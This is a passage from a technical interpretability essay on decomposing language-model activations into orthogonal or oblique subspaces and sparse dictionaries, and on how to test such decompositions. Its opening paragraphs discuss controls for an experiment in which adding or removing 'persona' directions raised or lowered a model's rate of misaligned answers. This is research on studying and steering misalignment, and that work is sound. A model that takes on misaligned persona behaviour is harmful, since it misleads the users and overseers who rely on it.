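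If removing the matched subspaces also prevented misalignment, the original result would reflect general disruption. If the misalignment rate stayed near 27%, the original result would depend on something specific to the persona directions other than their size. An intermediate rate would mean that both general disruption and the specific directions contributed.

The effect of a random vector can depend heavily on how it is chosen. In an informal experiment on GPT-2, adding vectors in uniformly random directions had much less effect than adding random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. Nadaf's other control may have the same weakness. Adding the main persona direction to the original model raised misalignment to 45.4%, while a random vector of equal length had no effect at doses that kept the answers coherent. Later layers may simply be less sensitive to the random vector,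 despite its equal length.

Matching the squared length may not be enough either. The disconnected unit in the toy network varies as much as the unit that carries the value, yet removing it changes nothing. A stricter control would match how much the removal changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. If removing a control subspace disrupted those predictions equally but had no effect on misalignment, general disruption would be a poor explanation for Nadaf's result.

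## What a full decomposition would have to show

Even with a perfect control, Nadaf's experiment would cover only four of the model's 5,120 dimensions at each of three layers. The claim that an activation space splits into perpendicular parts is about all of its dimensions. Evidence for that claim has to show that the parts together account for the activations, and that parts at other angles would not do so as well.

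### Four ways to take an activation apart

Most proposals write an activation vector f in the same way:

f = V₁z₁ + V₂z₂ + … + Vₙzₙ

The columns of each matrix Vᵢ span one subspace, and the list of numbers zᵢ gives the position within it. If Vᵢ has one column, the subspace is a single direction. Let V be all these matrices placed side by side. The proposals differ in what they allow V to be:

| Form | Condition on V | How to find the zᵢ | Sum of the dimensions |
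|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal partition | Square, with VᵀV = I | zᵢ = Vᵢᵀf | d |
| Direct sum | Square and invertible | z = V⁻¹f | d |
| Overcomplete dictionary | More columns than rows | Needs an extra rule, usually that few zᵢ are nonzero | More than d |
| Context-dependent dictionary | Varies with the text | Depends on how V may vary | No fixed limit |

In a direct sum, the subspaces can meet at any angle above zero, and every activation still splits in exactly one way. For "cat" and "happy", V has the columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the rows of V⁻¹ are the earlier probes, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). A direct sum is still a direct sum after any invertible change of coordinates, so it doesn't depend on the choice of inner product. An orthogonal partition also requires right angles between the subspaces, and angles depend on the inner product.

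The orthogonal partition is also the simpler hypothesis. Specifying a direct sum of 24 blocks of 32 dimensions takes 565,248 numbers, while an orthogonal partition with the same block sizes takes half as many. If both predicted new data equally well, this simplicity would be a reason to prefer the orthogonal partition.

In an overcomplete dictionary, the activation alone doesn't determine the feature values. The vectors for English, French and German in the earlier example add up to zero, so French at strength 2 gives the same activation as French at 3 with English and German at 1. The usual rule is to choose the description with the fewest active features. If no two vectors have a cosine larger than μ in absolute value, this choice is unique whenever the number of active features, s, satisfies

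s < ½(1 + 1/μ)

The three languages have μ = 0.5, so the condition allows one language at a time.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) applies the same condition to subspaces, where μ is the largest cosine between any vector in one subspace and any vector in another. Its autoencoder learns groups of directions and switches whole groups on or off. For GPT-2 Small, it has 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active on each token. Only 128 such groups could be mutually orthogonal.

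The condition can't hold for a dictionary of that size. For K subspaces of dimension r, the mean squared cosine of the principal angles is at least (Kr − d)/(d(K − 1)). This bound is 0.0076 here, so μ is at least 0.087 and the condition covers at most six active groups. Even if every group used only one of its directions, the condition would cover at most 15. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the autoencoder may still find the right groups without the theorem's guarantee.

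A dictionary that can change freely with the text explains nothing, because its first column could always be the activation itself. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, allow much less. They collected 1,400 sentences, with paraphrases and edits that change the meaning. For each of seven models they learned 256 directions, called atoms, that describe how activations move when the meaning changes but respond little to paraphrasing. The dictionary for text x is

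A(x) = A₀ diag(1 + r(x))

where each entry of r(x) lies between −1 and 1. The context can shrink an atom almost to nothing or nearly double its length, but it can't turn it. The angles between atoms are therefore the same in every text. Training also penalizes departures from orthogonality, so near-orthogonal atoms would not be evidence about the model.

Even changing the lengths makes texts harder to compare, because each text then has its own scale. In Mistral-7B, matching a paraphrase to its original among the 1,400 sentences worked 46% of the time with fixed lengths and 37% with variable ones. However, variable lengths also raised the ratio of the atoms' response to meaning changes over their response to paraphrases, from 1.27 to 1.42.

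### The budget of an orthogonal partition

The dimensions of mutually orthogonal subspaces in a d-dimensional space add up to at most d. GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions can therefore hold 768 orthogonal lines, 384 planes or 24 subspaces of 32 dimensions each. Neighbor distance minimization starts with 24 subspaces of 32 dimensions and can only merge them, so it can't find a smaller one. But Huang and Hahn think that a variable with few possible values, such as sentiment, probably has a tiny subspace of its own.

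An SAE for the same model can have tens of thousands of latents, so an orthogonal partition has to put many features in each block. It can do this because the number of dimensions limits how many variables can have their own block, but each variable can still take many values. For example, one 96-dimensional block in layer 4 mostly encodes the current token, which can be any of about 50,000. If every token had a random direction in that block, even the closest pair would be about 55 degrees apart. Only one token is current at a time, so the overlaps cause little interference.

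A model could also reuse a block for different variables in different contexts. Another block in layer 4 encodes repetition when the current token is fairly rare and has appeared before, and otherwise encodes the token itself. In layer 9, the block that carries the starting year in "The war lasted from the year 1732" also carries other material that the model copies from earlier in a text, such as the word fragment "ant". Huang and Hahn suggest that a detected pattern may overwrite the layer 4 block's default content, or that their search may have mixed two subspaces.

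Two variables can share a block only if the model never uses them at the same time. This can be tested, because a model that stores two variables in one block should perform worse on texts that require both. Topic, tone, tense and position are present together in almost any text, so they need separate blocks.

If a model has more variables than orthogonal blocks can hold, the blocks have to overlap. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of nearly orthogonal subspaces can grow exponentially with d, as it does for single directions. But the guaranteed number falls quickly for larger subspaces, because the exponent is divided by the square of the subspace dimension. The exponent for planes is therefore a quarter of the exponent for lines. The paper's upper bound is much higher, so the true capacity could be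 well above the guaranteed number.

### Features that need more than one dimension

Whether a block is one feature or several depends on what counts as a feature. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to every input on which it is active. They call it *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits the list into parts a and b in one of two ways:

- The parts are independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
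- The distribution is a mixture of two that never overlap, and in one of them b is always zero. Their example is dog breeds, each with its own direction.

A feature that no rotation and shift can split is *irreducible*. Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores:

separability index = the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations

mixture index = the largest share of inputs, over all v and c, for which |v · f + c| is less than ε times its root-mean-square value

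In these formulas, f is the feature's list of numbers and ε is 0.1. A feature is close to separable if the first score is low, and close to a mixture if the second is high.

Engels and colleagues grouped the SAE latents in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters. In one cluster, the days of the week lie in order around a circle. A circle isn't separable, because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other. The cluster scored 0.95 bits for separability and 0.48 for mixture, and ranked ninth of the 1,000 on the two scores combined.

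An evenly filled circle would have a mixture index of 0.22. The days score higher partly because they cluster around seven points. By the exact definition, seven isolated points are a mixture, since a line through any two of them contains a share of the data. So we can't tell from these scores by themselves whether the days are one feature or seven. Mistral 7B places "very late on Monday" further toward Tuesday along the circle, which is better evidence that the days are one feature.

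Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circle. They gave Mistral prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation to another day's position on the circle, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation. When they tried positions across the plane, the angle determined the answer. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, about as many as it would by guessing, so finding a shape doesn't show that a model can compute with it.

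The order of the days also shows why a decomposition has to describe the shape inside each subspace. If the days are evenly spaced in order around a circle, adding two days means rotating by about 103 degrees, whatever the starting day. If the same seven points were in a scrambled order, no single rotation would add two days, even though the plane and its angles with every other subspace would be the same.

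Single directions describe a circle poorly. If we approximate each point on a circle of radius 1 with a multiple of one direction, we need 16 directions to keep the error to at most 0.1, and 158 to keep it to at most 0.01. Two directions are enough if both can be active, but the usual SAE penalty on the sum of the coefficients discourages this. For a point halfway between two perpendicular directions, the coefficients sum to about 1.41, while a direction of its own would need a coefficient of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove general versions of both arguments.

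The extra directions are also arbitrary. When Engels and colleagues trained SAEs with ten latents on a circle, different random seeds produced different directions with nearly the same loss. The plane was the same each time, so it is more likely than the directions to be a property of the data.

### What the data can identify

Sometimes we can't determine the angles between features from activation data. Suppose "cat" and "happy", with representation vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), are independent and normally distributed with variance one. Two other such features, with the perpendicular representation vectors (1.13, 0.57) and (0.28, −0.57), give the activations the same covariance matrix. A normal distribution is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so we couldn't tell from any amount of data whether the features are 53 or 90 degrees apart.

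The same problem arises in any number of dimensions. After whitening, the density of normally distributed data depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotations don't change that distance, so every rotation gives independent parts. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free angles, and the covariance determines none of them. A decomposition is *identifiable* if the data determine everything about it except trivial choices, such as the order and scale of the features.

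Other statistics can remove the ambiguity. If "cat" and "happy" are each either present or absent, the activations lie at the corners of a parallelogram whose sides point along the two representation vectors. More generally, by a result from independent component analysis, independent features have identifiable directions if at most one of them is normally distributed. But features of real text are often correlated.

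A related limitation of the separability index is that it counts any normally distributed feature with two or more dimensions as separable, even if the model uses it as a unit. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are based on statistics rather than interventions. They also drafted a definition based on whether patching a subspace has the same effect as patching the whole activation, but preferred one that doesn't require a specific set of prompts.

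Interventions can distinguish cases that look the same in the data. Adding (1, 0) to an activation raises the "cat" reading without changing the "happy" reading, whereas adding (1.13, 0.57) raises both by about 0.7. If later layers use these two readings, the way those layers respond shows which decomposition matches the model. This experiment still needs the controls discussed earlier, since a patch can create an effect that the model doesn't normally have.

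### Tests that a decomposition could fail

Every orthogonal partition reconstructs the activation exactly, so exact reconstruction is not a useful test of how much a decomposition explains. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* separates the direction of the predicted token and up to about two dozen high-variance directions from a remainder of thousands of dimensions. The parts add up to the activation with zero error. But interventions on the remainder disrupted the models' output, so the decomposition includes most of the space without explaining what it does.

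How much a decomposition leaves unexplained also depends on the measure. The four blocks in layer 9 of GPT-2 that Huang and Hahn couldn't interpret make up a sixth of the dimensions but account for 43% of the variance. In the year task, patching any one of them lowered the probability of valid answers by at most 1.2 percentage points. Researchers could test a decomposition more generally by keeping only the parts they can explain, setting the others to their averages, and recording how much worse the model predicts ordinary text. The atoms would leave a large gap on this test because they are intended to cover only changes in meaning. In Mistral, they also miss about half the squared length of a typical change in meaning.

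Repeating the search should also produce the same decomposition. When Huang and Hahn raised their merging threshold from 0.04 to 0.05, the number of blocks per layer in GPT-2 rose from 11–13 to 12–15. The average test score stayed the same, so the tests don't determine the number of blocks. Researchers could check repeatability directly by running the search on two sets of texts and measuring the principal angles between matching blocks. The mean squared cosine would be close to 1 for a block found both times, compared with 0.08 for two unrelated 64-dimensional blocks.

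Ahtesham and Zhong compared their atoms in a similar way across five training runs per model. The subspaces spanned by the atoms had similarities of 0.81 to 0.89, but the individual atoms agreed less well, with average cosines of 0.66 to 0.77, or angles of roughly 40 to 49 degrees. All the runs for a model started from the same principal components, which makes agreement more likely, and they don't claim that the atoms are strictly identifiable. Separately trained networks may have coordinates that differ by a rotation, so for them one would compare the angles between blocks and what each block does.

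The last requirement is a fair contest with non-orthogonal alternatives. Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison of their groups with three kinds of ordinary SAE is a good model for one. In GPT-2 Small, every dictionary had 24,576 directions with about 120 active at a time, and they trained each kind with three random seeds:

| Measure | Groups of six | Best ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality kept when the reconstruction replaces the activation | 98.7% | 99.7% |
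| Share of a concept's representation carried by units other than its main ones | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of short written explanations in predicting when a unit is active | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The groups kept related values together better than ordinary SAEs did, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately and were harder to describe. Part of the reconstruction gap may exist because the ordinary SAEs had more freedom to fit each activation. Both methods used the same number of active directions, but specifying 20 of 4,096 groups takes about 179 bits, while specifying 120 of 24,576 separate latents takes about 1,089.

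This comparison didn't include an orthogonal partition. Huang and Hahn studied the same model but used different layers and tests, so we can't compare their scores with these. A fair test would add an overcomplete dictionary to the comparison of orthogonal and oblique partitions proposed earlier, and fit all three to the same activations with equal tuning effort.

The orthogonal partition is a special case of a direct sum, so it can't beat the best direct sum on the data used to fit them. Choosing between them therefore requires testing both on new data and new tasks.
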